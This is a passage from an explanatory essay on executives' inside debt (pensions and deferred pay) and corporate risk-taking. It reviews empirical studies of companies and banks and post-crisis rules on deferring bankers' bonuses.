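Even if companies grant SERPs entirely for tax reasons, executives still lose much of the money in a bankruptcy, and Section 409A, the tax rule on deferred pay, usually stops them from collecting it early. Alces and Galle's findings about why companies grant inside debt therefore cannot show whether it makes managers more careful. Evidence of that has to come from what managers do, or at least from what lenders and investors expect them to do.

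SERPs and deferred compensation plans receive similar tax treatment, so if the link between inside debt and cheap loans only reflected which companies seek tax savings, it should appear for both kinds of plan. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* finds it only for SERPs. That counts against a pure tax explanation, although loan terms are evidence only of what lenders expect.

The British tax changes allow a more direct test, because the government changed executives' pensions without directly changing how risky their companies were. Li and Zhao average each company's figures over the three years before each reform and over the three years after it, and check whether the companies whose chief executives' pensions fell most then took the most risk, measured by cash holdings, research spending, investment and share volatility. They have data on 95 companies for the 2006 reform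 and 97 for the 2011 cut.

They find almost no evidence of an effect. Their main analysis uses three measures of inside debt and repeats each comparison without companies that changed chief executive, which makes 48 estimates. Two are statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. For companies where pensions had fallen relative to equity, one of these estimates shows lower cash holdings, as the theory predicts, and the other shows less volatile share prices, which contradicts it.

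A British company normally keeps pension assets in a separate fund, so the pensions may have been too safe to make anyone cautious. But many of these funds held less than they owed, and the government's insurance covers only about £41,000 a year, so a chief executive could lose a great deal if the company failed. Li and Zhao also find no link between the chief executive's pension and cash holdings at companies with underfunded pensions. A few executives could avoid the risk of loss by moving their pensions to a scheme that did not depend on the company.

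This test could still have missed a modest effect. Only about a third of the yearly observations involve a chief executive with a formula-based pension, so many companies had no inside debt to lose. The years after the 2006 reform also include the financial crisis, when share volatility rose by more than eight percentage points even after allowing for changes in pensions, size and debt. A rise that large would easily hide a change of one or two points caused by pensions.

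Alces and Galle offer a reason to believe the result. A chief executive may have a salary, a bonus, several grants of options and shares, and a pension, and the same decision affects each one differently. The two argue, from behavioural economics, that people cannot keep weighing so many financial consequences at once and rely on mental shortcuts instead, so adding another incentive may change nothing. This is most plausible when default is a remote possibility, as it was for most of the companies in the British study. An executive whose company is close to failing has a much simpler calculation, but the British study includes too few such cases to test whether inside debt matters then.

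## How the creditor's incentive is weakened or reversed

When a company is close to failing, inside debt discourages an executive from gambling only if the executive has to wait for the money and would lose more of it in a worse failure. Executives and boards can change both conditions, sometimes just as the company gets into trouble.

### Taking the money out first

In the weeks before Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, some of its executives withdrew more than $50 million of deferred pay. Enron's plans allowed early withdrawals if the executive gave up 10% of the money. If unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, an executive who waits loses 70% of the balance in a default, so withdrawing early is worth the 10% penalty once the chance of default is above one in seven. Executives may not get to keep the money, because a court can order insiders to return some payments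 made in the year before a bankruptcy.

Section 409A of the tax code later made this exit much more expensive. An executive who pays income tax at 37% normally keeps 63 cents of each deferred dollar, but would keep at most 43 cents after a forbidden early withdrawal. With the same recovery of 30 cents, breaking the rule pays only if the chance of default is above about 45%. A chief executive who foresees trouble a year ahead can still lawfully resign and collect the money after the six-month wait.

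*CEO Investment of Deferred Compensation Plans and Firm Performance* (Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues, 2019) examines early withdrawals of deferred pay at 969 US companies between 2006 and 2015. Chief executives were no more likely to withdraw money early when their company was in distress. But the study defines distress broadly, and about 90% of the distressed companies were still in the sample a year later, so the result is weak evidence of what executives do in the last weeks before a bankruptcy.

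A company can also protect pension money without paying it out. In 2002 Delta Air Lines put money for its senior executives' pensions into trusts that its creditors could not reach, and it went bankrupt in 2005. American Airlines' parent company put about $41 million into a similar trust for 45 executives in 2002. The trust became public in April 2003, just after employees had voted to accept large pay cuts, and the chief executive, Donald Carty, resigned within days. The executives at both companies were still owed their pensions, but they no longer stood to lose the part covered by the trusts if the company failed.

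Protection of this kind can make a manager less careful than one who has no pension at all. Suppose a manager owns 10% of the shares, dislikes risk, and values wealth at the square root of its amount in millions of dollars. In the example of the company that owes $60 million, a manager with only the shares scores the safe project ($100 million) at 2.00 and the bad gamble ($150 million or $30 million) at 1.50. With another $10 million protected in a trust, the safe project scores 3.74 and the gamble 3.76, so the manager takes the gamble. If the $10 million is instead an unsecured claim that would lose half its value in a failure, the gamble scores 3.30, the safe project still scores 3.74, and the manager refuses the gamble.

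Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang (2014), in *Executive Compensation Structure and Credit Spreads*, build a more general model with the same result and test it on 504 US companies between 2006 and 2011. They treat ordinary pensions as protected from default, and SERPs and deferred pay as exposed to it. Companies that owed their chief executives more exposed debt, relative to the executives' equity and the company's own leverage, had lower CDS spreads. Protected pensions had no clear relation to spreads.

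The estimated effect of exposed debt is small. A 10% increase in relative leverage goes with a spread about 1% lower, or 2.4 basis points at the average company. When Colonnello and colleagues use two instruments, the typical inside debt in the company's industry and tax rates in the states where many Americans retire, the estimate rises to 44 basis points, which is hard to believe for such a small change in pay. The first instrument in particular may not solve the problem it is meant to, because inside debt in an industry may change along with the industry's safety. The distinction between protected and exposed pay is more convincing than either estimate, because it matches the earlier finding that only SERPs go with cheaper loans.

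### What the account tracks

Deferred pay can also stop working like debt while it stays in the company, if the executive links it to the company's own shares. Cambrea and colleagues cite a survey of 113 companies in which 34% offered this option in 2017, up from 21% the year before. The insurer Aetna offered only its own shares and a fixed-income fund, and the manufacturer Leggett & Platt gave executives a financial reward for linking their accounts to its shares.

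Suppose the manager of the example company has 10% of the shares, worth $4 million under the safe project, and $6 million of deferred pay. If the company fails after the bad gamble, it pays half of whatever it owes the manager. The manager's total then depends on what the account tracks:

| The $6 million account tracks | Safe project | Bad gamble, on average | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
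| A fixed sum | $10 million | $9 million | Safe project |
| The company's shares | $10 million | $11.25 million | Bad gamble |
| An asset worth $12 million if the company fails and nothing otherwise | $4 million | $7.5 million | Bad gamble |

Relative leverage, as researchers usually measure it, starts at 1 in every row, because companies have to disclose the size of the account but not its investments. If the account holds the company's shares, the manager effectively owns a quarter of the equity and no debt. If it holds the asset that pays only after a failure, the manager is insured against the company's collapse and has a reason to make it more likely.

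The model in Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues (2016), *Abandon Ship*, an earlier version of the same study, combines the last two cases. The manager chooses q, the chance of a very bad result, and a higher q also makes a very good result more likely. The company defaults only after the very bad result. Ordinary deferred pay is worth (1 − q) × D, where D is the sum the company has promised, because the manager receives it only if the company survives. If the manager can choose the investments, the account is instead worth

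s × P_E + (1 − s) × q × C

where s is the part that tracks the company's shares, P_E is the value of the equity, and C is what the other assets pay after a default. More risk therefore lowers the value of ordinary deferred pay but raises the value of the hedge.

In the calibrated model, a manager whose company has poor prospects moves the deferred-pay account out of the company's shares and takes more risk than a manager with ordinary deferred pay. The difference grows with the amount of deferred pay, so a board that deferred more pay to encourage caution would make the problem worse.

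This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that the hedge pays only when the company does badly and that the manager receives the payment in full even though the company has defaulted. Mutual funds rarely gain because one particular company has failed, so few executives could find such a hedge on a menu of them. Whatever the balance tracks, it is also usually an unsecured claim, which may not be paid in full after a default. An executive who sells company shares in the account will more often move into something like a bond fund. That is a move from the second row of the table to the first, which makes the manager more careful.

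Many accounts track the company's shares. Since the investments are secret, Cambrea and colleagues compare each account's yearly return with the return on the company's shares. For 189 of 779 chief executives, the correlation was above 0.9, which suggests that nearly all of the risky part of the account was in company stock.

They also find that the link weakens in distress. According to the published version, when the share return is 10 percentage points higher, the account's return is 1.8 points higher in normal years but only 1.1 points higher in distressed ones, about 40% less. Executives probably moved out of company shares. An account in a broad stock fund would also show some link, because most shares rise and fall together, but the link and its weakening both appear in the part of the share return that differs from the industry's average.

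However, executives moved late. The link weakened most clearly in the year after a company entered distress, and the accounts still earned poor returns in the year distress began, so executives don't seem to have used inside knowledge to get out early. About three-quarters of chief executives were net sellers of their company's shares in a typical year, and this proportion hardly changed around the start of distress, possibly because they found it easier to change a hidden account than to sell shares publicly.

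It is much less clear that these executives then took more risk. The 2016 version reports that assets were more volatile in distressed years when the account's return departed from its usual relation to the share price, but the extra volatility is significant only at the 10% level. Bond spreads were also about 1.7 percentage points higher in such years. The test has a serious weakness, because it treats any unusually large gap between the two returns as a sign that the account is weakly linked to the share price. Large gaps are more likely when the share price moves sharply, so volatile companies may be classed as having weak links even if their executives have not touched their accounts. The published version drops these tests and makes only a theoretical argument about the effect on risk.

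The evidence therefore supports the second row of the table better than the third. Deferred pay often works like equity in good times, and some of it becomes more like debt in bad times. Whether it ever becomes insurance against the company's failure depends on how much executives recover in bankruptcy, which these data don't measure.

### When unsecured creditors want a gamble

Even a manager who holds an ordinary unsecured claim may want to gamble if other lenders come first. Suppose the company owes 40 million to secured lenders and 20 million to unsecured ones, including the manager, and its assets have fallen to 40 million. If it stops now, the secured lenders take everything. It could instead take an even gamble that leaves it worth 70 million or nothing, or a long shot with a one-in-ten chance of 400 million and otherwise nothing. The average payments, in millions, are:

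| | Stop now | Even gamble on 70 or 0 | One-in-ten chance of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Unsecured lenders | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 5 | 34 |
| Total | 40 | 35 | 40 |

The even gamble destroys $5 million of value on average, but the unsecured lenders gain $10 million because they would receive nothing if the firm stopped. A manager with 10% of the unsecured debt and 10% of the shares gains $1.5 million on average. Holding equal fractions of debt and equity prevents this only if the debt includes the secured loans. With 10% of all three claims, the manager would receive $4 million by stopping and an average of $3.5 million by gambling.

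Unsecured lenders still want less risk than shareholders do. Shareholders prefer the long shot, but unsecured lenders prefer the even gamble because they can never receive more than 20 million. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Risk-Taking Motivation of Subordinated Debtholders* (Heller, Peleg Lazar and Raviv, 2019) works out when junior creditors want more risk, and corrects an earlier claim by Fischer Black and John Cox that junior creditors of a weak company always gain from it.

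Let S be the debt that comes first, U the debt that comes after it, and V the present value of the company's assets. In a model where asset values follow the standard assumptions of option pricing, and ignoring interest, the junior creditors gain from some risk only if

V < √(S × (S + U))

For debts of 40 and 20, the threshold is about 49. Above it, any added risk hurts the unsecured lenders. Below it, their claim is worth most at a yearly volatility of

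√(ln(S × (S + U) / V²) / T)

where T is the number of years until the debt falls due. With one year left, the best volatility for them is about 41% when assets are worth 45, and 64% when assets are worth 40. Shareholders have no such limit.

The amount of secured debt matters as much as the manager's own holding. The threshold would fall to about 35 if the company owed 20 to secured lenders and 40 to unsecured ones, and rise to about 55 if it owed 50 and 10. A SERP is therefore a less reliable restraint at a company that has pledged most of its assets. An earlier study found that companies with high inside debt tend to rely on commercial loans and credit lines. Banks often demand collateral for these.

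Unsecured creditors usually recover something. Cambrea and colleagues cite an estimate that unsecured US bonds trade at an average of 39% of their face value after a default. In the example, the unsecured lenders would recover 39% if the company's assets were worth about 48, just below the threshold. They would have a little to gain from some risk, but much less than lenders who expect to recover nothing.

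Owning shares can make a manager more willing to gamble. In the 2014 model by Colonnello and colleagues, a risk-averse manager with a large unsecured pension responds to extra shares by taking less risk in good times and more in bad. Close to default, caution no longer protects the pension well, and a successful gamble would save both the pension and the shares. Their data fit this account, since larger shareholdings went with higher CDS spreads only where the chief executive's inside debt was large and mostly unsecured.

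Later versions of the paper cast doubt on this finding. Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang (2016), in *Direct and indirect risk-taking incentives of inside debt*, state that the link between shareholdings and credit spreads grows stronger as inside debt becomes more senior, the opposite of the 2014 result. The abstract of the 2017 journal version says only that the size and seniority of inside debt shape the relation. It is safer to conclude only that inside debt and shares each affect the incentives the other creates, without relying on either direction.

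### Creditors in a hurry

A lender who expects repayment next year may not care what happens to the company afterwards. Suppose a company will have 65 in cash next year, when it must repay 60. It could spend 10 now on research that will bring in 30 five years later. If nobody will lend it more, the research will leave it with 55 next year and it will default. Lenders due to be repaid next year therefore want it to cancel the research, although the research would bring in three times its cost. Someone expecting a pension from the company for the next 20 years might prefer to renegotiate the loan and keep the research.

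Lenders with this kind of short horizon seem to influence executives' pay. Rice Business' *Short-Term CEO Pay Isn’t Always a Mistake* describes a study in which Brian Akins and three co-authors examined 1,268 loan agreements at 186 companies between 2007 and 2018. They compared companies that had barely broken a loan condition with companies that had barely met one. The two groups should have been in similar financial health, so later differences between them probably came from the breach, which lets a bank demand changes or early repayment.

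After a breach, boards let chief executives earn their performance pay about six months sooner, shortening the wait by 26% to 30%. The share of pay that depended on short-term accounting targets, such as yearly earnings, rose by 47% to 87%. Total pay did not fall. When companies disclosed the new contracts, their bond prices rose and the CDS spread for the next year fell by about 4%. The response was strongest where loans were close to maturity or the company had little cash.

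A 4% fall is small, since it would reduce a spread of 2% to 1.92%. The comparison of near misses is also better evidence about pay than about default risk, because a company that has broken its loan terms may announce other changes around the same time as the new contract. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a lender worried about being repaid next year wants the manager to worry about that year's earnings. Share prices reacted little, so investors don't seem to have thought the shorter horizon did much harm.

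Creditors can also be more patient than shareholders. In *Optimal Short-Termism* (Hackbarth, Rivera and Wong, 2018), a company has debt that never falls due, and its manager divides effort between raising current profits and growing the company. More work on one makes work on the other harder. Shareholders receive the extra profits at once, but if the company later defaults, creditors take over its assets, including any growth the manager has added.

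Suppose there is a 40% chance that the company will default before an investment pays off. Even perfectly patient shareholders then value a future dollar at 60 cents, and would rather have 70 cents of profit today. So they reward the manager for putting more effort into current profits than shareholders of a debt-free company would want. This tendency grows stronger as the company nears default, and it harms the creditors.

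Hackbarth and colleagues estimate that these distorted incentives reduce the company's total value by about 1%, and that excessive attention to the short term accounts for up to half of that loss. If less patient shareholders take control, with a discount rate one percentage point higher, the company's debt loses about 5% of its value and its equity about 1%. These estimates come from a calibrated model, not from observed companies.

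The lenders in the study by Akins and co-authors gained from a shorter horizon, while the lenders in this model lose from one, mainly because their loans have different maturities. A creditor doesn't necessarily care about the long run. A bonus deferred for one year gives a manager a creditor's dislike of default, but no reason to care about a loss that will appear in year five. Shares that the manager can't sell for ten years give a long horizon, but with a shareholder's taste for risk. Only a claim that is both debt-like and slow to pay, such as a SERP that pays a yearly income through retirement, makes the manager care about defaults far in the future.

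### After the manager retires

Because an executive pension pays out for decades after retirement, the people with the most to lose from a default no longer run the company, and their successors may have little inside debt. In the data from *Cannot Afford to Let Go* (Gonzalez, Hagendorff and Voulgaris, 2018), chief executives retired at an average age of almost 61, with pension claims worth more than $10 million, of which about $6 million was unfunded. Their successors were 52 on average, an age at which most executives have not yet built up a large pension.

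Retired executives may still influence a company's decisions through their successor's pay. Gonzalez and colleagues study 438 retirements between 2007 and 2011. They measure how much the successor's wealth would rise if the share price became more volatile, a gain that depends mostly on share options. On average, a rise of one percentage point in volatility was worth $111,000 to the new chief executive. It was worth less where the retiring executive had a larger pension claim on the company.

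This relation held only for SERPs. Ordinary pensions are largely safe in a bankruptcy, and companies tend to pay out deferred compensation soon after an executive leaves, so neither gives a retired executive much reason to worry about later defaults. The relation also disappeared where executives could withdraw from their SERPs. It was stronger where the retiring executive had served longer or sat on the committee that nominates directors. Retiring executives with larger claims were also more likely to stay on the board.

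These details fit the idea that retired executives protect their pensions, but they have another possible explanation. Stable companies may keep their chief executives longer, which produces larger SERPs, and then hire cautious successors who want fewer options. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise readers to treat the findings mainly as correlations. They also use local divorce rates and house prices as instruments, arguing that both affect how much pay an executive wants to defer. House prices are a doubtful instrument because they follow the local economy, which can also affect a company's risk and how it pays its managers.

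If retired executives have this influence, they are likely to favor too much caution. Most of their options end at retirement or within about three years, and they can sell their shares, but the SERP continues. Suppose a retired executive of the example company has a $6 million SERP and no shares. The good gamble ($180 million or $40 million) would lower the average value of the SERP to $5 million, so the executive would want a successor who refuses the gamble, even though it raises the company's average value.

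## Banks: the financial crisis and mandatory deferral of bonuses

Banks have more debt than almost any other business, and they owe much of it to people who have little reason to worry about repayment. This makes risk-shifting more tempting for a bank's shareholders and harder for its lenders to stop, so if inside debt makes managers careful, the effect should be most likely to appear at banks. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, researchers checked whether banks that owed their chief executives more had fared better. Meanwhile, regulators began to make bankers wait for their bonuses.

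### Why banks are the hardest case

A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 94 has equity of 6. This is close to the average for large US banks at the end of 2006, which was 6.7% of tangible assets in the sample used in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010). The example bank can carry on safely or take a gamble that leaves its assets worth 110 or 85 with equal chance, an average of 97.5. The gamble raises the shareholders' average from 6 to 8 and lowers the creditors' from 94 to 89.5. At the earlier example company, which owed only 60, the same gamble would have cost the shareholders 2.5 and the creditors nothing. A bank's shareholders can thus gain from a project that loses money on average, which the owners of an ordinary company would reject.

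Ordinary lenders would charge more interest or impose covenants. But insured depositors get their money back whatever the bank does, and other lenders may expect a government rescue, so the expected loss of 4.5 falls largely on the deposit insurer or the taxpayer. Srivastav, Armitage and Hagendorff (2014), in *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and Risk-shifting*, compare this safety net to a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price however little it is worth. Like any option, the safety net becomes more valuable as risk increases.

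Inside debt may also stop influencing executives sooner at a bank. A bank holding company that fails goes through ordinary bankruptcy. If a bank without a holding company fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes charge and can cancel the executive's contract, as Bennett, Güntay and Unal explain in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2010). The executive must then claim damages alongside the trade creditors, and depositors are paid before either.

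Suppose the bank has assets of 100 and owes 90 to depositors and 4 to unsecured creditors. By the formula in the previous section, the unsecured creditors begin to gain from extra risk once assets fall below √(90 × 94), or about 92. The bank reaches that point after losing 8% of its assets. The company that owed 40 to secured lenders and 20 to unsecured ones would have had to lose about half its value.

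### Inside debt in 2006 and losses in the crisis

Bennett and colleagues collected figures on what 371 US banks and holding companies owed their chief executives at the end of 2006, when the new disclosure rules had just made this possible. They compared these amounts with Moody's KMV estimates, from the end of 2008, of each bank's probability of default within a year. The average probability had risen from 0.13% to 3.21% in two years. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016) covers 319 listed banks that owed inside debt to their chief executive or chief financial officer, and measures their shareholders' losses between July 2007 and March 2009.

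The table sets their main results beside two others, one on payouts to shareholders and one on chief executives' shareholdings.

| Study | US banks | One standard deviation more of | Goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 371 | Inside debt relative to inside equity, 2006 | A default probability 1.05 percentage points lower at the end of 2008 |
| van Bekkum | 319 | Relative leverage, 2006 | A share price loss 8.0 points smaller, where the average loss was 53% |
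| Srivastav and colleagues | 103 | Inside debt, 2007–2011 | A cut in payouts of 0.13% of assets |
| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | 95 | Gain from a 1% rise in the share price, 2006 | Share returns 9.6 points lower in 2007–2008 |

One standard deviation is a very large difference in van Bekkum's sample. It multiplies relative leverage by about nine, which would take the median chief executive from 0.34 to about 3. A loss 8 points smaller is worth having, but no board could achieve it by adjusting a pension slightly.

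The figure of 0.34 also makes bankers look more like creditors than they were, because it counts only the bank's borrowings and not its deposits. The median bank had borrowings of $0.3 billion and total liabilities of $1.9 billion, so including deposits would reduce the figure to roughly 0.05. Bennett and colleagues count all liabilities. Their average bank had a debt-to-equity ratio of 5.34, while the average chief executive's was 0.37. Nearly all these managers were on the shareholders' side by this measure, so the studies compare managers with very little inside debt to managers with somewhat more. They provide almost no evidence about the equal fractions that Jensen and Meckling recommended.

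Actual failures fit the same pattern as estimated default risk. Between 2007 and 2011, 36 of the 371 institutions lost their main bank, and failure was less likely where the chief executive had held more inside debt relative to equity. The result also holds when Bennett and colleagues enter inside debt and inside equity as separate variables, so it doesn't come only from executives who owned few shares.

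Van Bekkum's data provide some evidence of how the safer banks differed. Where the chief executive's relative leverage was one standard deviation higher, write-downs and loan-loss provisions were smaller by about 0.8% of assets, against an average of 3.3%. These banks also had a smaller volume of bad property loans. In the first half of 2007, their repo borrowing (very short-term loans against securities) grew by about 18 percentage points less. Many banks could no longer renew such loans in 2008.

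The two studies report opposite results for fees and other non-interest income. Bennett and colleagues find that banks with more inside debt earned more of this income, and suggest that fees from managing customers' wealth are a safe way to make up for lost profits. Van Bekkum finds that such banks earned less of it, and treats this income as a sign of risky, non-traditional business. Both findings could be correct, because one study divides this income by assets and the other by the bank's operating income. But the researchers interpret both results as caution, and an explanation that could fit either result only weakly supports the theory.

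### Did the pensions make the banks safer?

If a bank's shares had soared in the boom, its chief executive would have held a lot of equity, and so had a low ratio of inside debt, just before the shares collapsed. Van Bekkum checks for this by adding earlier share returns to the analysis, and the result holds. He also addresses a problem he sees in earlier work, including a paper by Frederick Tung and Xue Wang later published as *Bank CEOs, Inside Debt Compensation, and the Global Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks that fail drop out of the data, which can make the survivors look safer than the original group. About 17% of his banks left the stock exchange during the period, and he includes what their shareholders received at the end.

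It is harder to rule out that banks that were already careful chose to pay this way. In 2006, bank examiners gave better ratings to banks with more inside debt for their capital, management, earnings and exposure to market prices. The examiners were not required to consider the chief executive's pension, so their ratings are independent evidence that these banks were sounder before the crisis, but they don't show whether the pension was the reason. Having any inside debt at all also predicted lower default risk. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it may be a sign of a broader programme of risk management, in which case ordering other banks to grant pensions would not make them adopt the rest of the programme.

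They use the executive's age and state income tax as instruments to isolate the effect of the pension. The result holds, but both instruments raise the same doubts here as in studies of other companies.

The relation disappears among banks with more than $100 billion of assets. Failures of these banks do the most damage, and governments are most likely to rescue them. Bennett and colleagues think the chief executives of these banks may be too rich to respond to small changes in any kind of pay. The expectation of a rescue could also explain the result, since a pension is safe if the government won't let the bank fail. But few banks are this large, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

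Payouts to shareholders are closer to a management decision that can be observed directly. Srivastav and colleagues follow 103 banks over 442 bank-years and find that chief executives with more inside debt were more likely to cut payouts and cut them further. The estimate in the table implies a cut of about $86 million for the average bank. The cuts were larger at banks that had taken government money under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), where a dividend moved money from taxpayers to shareholders. Some doubt remains about whether inside debt caused the cuts. When a bank's share price falls, its chief executive's relative leverage rises because options lose value faster than shares, and the bank also has good reason to cut its dividend.

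A manager's caution may benefit lenders at the shareholders' expense. *Better Safe than Sorry?*, a study of bank takeovers, finds that deals made by chief executives with high inside debt shift wealth from shareholders to lenders.

### What bankers lost and what they had already taken out

Fahlenbrach and Stulz find that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more to gain from a rising share price. Many people blamed the crisis on bankers who profited from short-term gains and left others with the losses, but that explanation implies that banks should have done best where chief executives had the most of their own money in the shares. The median chief executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times a year's pay. Returns were no worse at banks that paid their chief executives large cash bonuses or gave them options that rewarded volatility.

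The executives don't seem to have expected the crash. They sold only about 2% of their shares in a typical quarter of 2007 and 2008, and a search of the filings found no transactions to hedge the rest. Chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders.

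That is compatible with the theory of inside debt. Shareholders with 6 at stake in a bank with assets of 100 can gain from risks that harm everybody else, so making the manager think like them does not protect against those risks. The theory does not require anyone to have acted cynically.

A loss on shares still held can hide how much an executive has already sold. Defenders of bankers' pay cited Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, who supposedly lost $1 billion on his shares when the bank collapsed in 2008. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Lehman had taken out about $1 billion since 2000, and the top five at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion, and nobody recovered the bonuses afterwards. The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009) reports that the ten executives together received $491 million in cash bonuses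 and $1,966 million from selling shares, an average total of $246 million each.

The two accounts differ mostly in the years they cover. If an executive sold shares steadily from 2000 to 2006 and then kept the rest, one account would show the large proceeds and the other the large loss. Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (2011), dispute the idea that executives merely failed to foresee the risks. According to strategy+business' *Short-term Compensation and Banking Failure*, they find a link between executives' share sales and the institutions the crisis hit hardest. Selling leaves an executive with less to lose when the bank takes its final, largest risks, but it doesn't prove foresight, because anyone with most of their wealth in one company has reason to sell.

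Cash bonuses were a fifth of the money the ten executives took out, so a rule that deferred those bonuses but did not cover shares would not have applied to most of that money.

### Making bankers wait

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, issued international standards for bankers' pay in September 2009. Under these standards, banks should defer 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior executives, and of other staff whose decisions can seriously harm the bank, for at least three years. For the most senior, the deferred share should be more than 60%. At least half of the bonus should be in shares or something similar, and the bank should be able to reduce the deferred part if results turn out badly.

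A bank can take back a bonus through malus, which cancels deferred pay before the bank hands it over, or through clawback, which recovers money the banker has already received. Malus is much easier to use because the bank just doesn't pay, and the banker has to sue. With clawback, the bank has to pursue somebody who may have spent the money, paid tax on it or left the country. Both usually require misconduct or a failure of risk management, not just a loss.

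A deferred bonus in shares isn't inside debt, and the banker at the example bank would still prefer the gamble that raises the shares' average value from 6 to 8. Van Bekkum makes a similar objection to the post-crisis reforms, many of which gave shareholders more say over pay. He argues that if the aim is to limit risk, power should move towards the lenders instead.

Britain went furthest on time. From 2016 its most senior bankers had to wait seven years for the last of their deferred bonus and three years for the first part. In October 2025 the regulators cut the full period to four years and allowed payments to begin after one, partly to make London more attractive to banks. For a deferred bonus of £600,000 paid in equal instalments, the change looks like this:

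| | Rules from 2016 | Rules from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | £120,000 in each of years 3 to 7 | £150,000 in each of years 1 to 4 |
| Average wait | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Still unpaid after year 2 | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| Still unpaid after year 4 | £360,000 | Nothing |

If a bad loan came to light in the fifth year, the bank could therefore once have applied malus to up to £360,000. Now there would be no deferred pay left to reduce, and the bank would have to rely on clawback, which has practical difficulties.

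In the European Union, bankers whose work carries material risk must generally wait at least four years for at least 40% of their bonus, and senior managers of significant banks must wait at least five. The deferred share is 60% for very large bonuses. The latest revision of the EU's banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, kept these periods. The EU still limits bonuses to the size of the banker's fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval, a cap that Britain abolished in 2023.

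The United States has no comparable rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told six agencies to prohibit pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions. They proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016. The 2016 proposal would have required the largest banks to defer 60% of senior executives' yearly incentive pay for four years and make it recoverable for seven. Some of the agencies revived the 2016 text in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not join them, and no final rule has followed. Listed American companies, including banks, must recover bonuses that were based on faulty accounts, but this requirement does not cover bonuses for correctly reported profits on loans that later go bad.

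### When compulsory deferral backfires

Deferring bonuses for longer is not always better, as Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp explain in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022). Waiting reveals more about whether a banker was careful, but bankers value money paid later less than the bank does, so the bank has to promise more of it. A bank that is free to choose the delay weighs these two effects, but it considers only its own gain from the banker's care and ignores the losses that fall on the deposit insurer or taxpayers.

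In a simple example, being careful takes a banker effort worth $100,000. If the banker is careless, the damage has a 20% chance of coming to light within one year, 50% within three years and 60% within seven years, and the banker then loses the bonus. A careful banker always receives it. The banker wants a 10% larger bonus for each year of waiting, while the bank doesn't mind when it pays.

| Wait | Chance of catching carelessness | Bonus needed, as valued by the banker today | What the bank must promise |
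|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| 3 years | 50% | $200,000 | $266,000 |
| 7 years | 60% | $167,000 | $325,000 |

The bank would choose to defer the bonus for three years. Suppose the banker's care is worth $300,000 to shareholders. If a regulator requires seven years, that care costs the bank more than $300,000, so the bank stops paying for it. The rule has made the banker less careful, even though each deferred dollar depends on better information.

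The result changes if the banker could earn a lot elsewhere. Suppose the bank has to offer pay worth $500,000 to keep the banker. Without a deferral rule, it would make $200,000 depend on later results and pay the rest immediately. A rule that defers all of the pay for three years puts the whole $500,000 at risk. Carelessness then costs the banker $250,000 on average instead of $100,000, which is enough to justify more expensive precautions.

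Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp reach the same conclusion more generally. A moderate requirement reliably increases care only if the manager has good alternatives. Otherwise the effect depends on how quickly information arrives, and a very strict requirement always reduces care. Star traders probably do have good alternatives, which favours moderate deferral for them. The theory doesn't determine how long the deferral should last. Problems with mortgages may appear within three years, while those from a fraud or a long-dated insurance contract can take ten, so a single period for the whole industry will be too long for some jobs and too short for others.

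Banks can also respond by paying more salary and less bonus. Salary isn't deferred, and a careless banker keeps it.

### A bond that pays the fines

In October 2014, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed using deferred pay as a performance bond. Banks would defer part of the pay of senior managers and important risk-takers as debt, for as long as a decade. If a bank had to pay a large fine, the money would come first from the deferred pay and only then from shareholders. Dudley chose a decade because misconduct often takes years to come to light and longer to punish.

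This differs from an executive pension, which loses value only when the bank fails or comes close to failing. That may never happen at a very large bank. A $1 billion fine can cost a large bank's managers a great deal even if the bank remains solvent.

The weak point is that the pool is shared. Suppose 5,000 people each have $200,000 in it, for a total of $1 billion. A trader has a scheme that will earn a $1 million bonus but has a 10% chance of costing the bank the whole pool in fines. The trader's expected loss from the pool is only $20,000. Dudley answered that colleagues would have a reason to speak up, since they would lose money through someone else's misconduct. The other 4,999 have a combined expected loss of almost $100 million, but they can speak up only if they know about the scheme, and each has the same small stake as the trader.

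### Bonuses paid as bank debt

Other proposals would give bankers a claim much like that of the bank's other lenders. In a 2009 lecture reported in *New Thompson Professor Invested*, Frederick Tung suggested that a bank pay its managers partly in its own publicly traded debt. A European expert group led by Erkki Liikanen recommended in 2012 that bonuses include the bank's bonds, and Srivastav and colleagues cite this recommendation in support of paying bankers partly in debt.

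The two largest Swiss banks came closest to doing it. UBS introduced a deferred contingent capital plan for bonuses earned in 2012. The awards pay interest and fall due after five years. They imitate the bonds that banks issue to absorb losses, which lose their value if the bank's capital falls too low or the authorities have to save it. An ordinary employee loses the award if the bank's core capital drops below 7% of its risk-weighted assets, and a member of the executive board loses it below 10%. Board members also lost a fifth of the award for each year the bank made a loss, so an award of $1 million would shrink to $600,000 after two years of losses.

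Credit Suisse paid part of its 2008 bonuses in a fund of its own troubled assets. For 2013 it introduced contingent capital awards, which resembled UBS's but typically fell due after three years.

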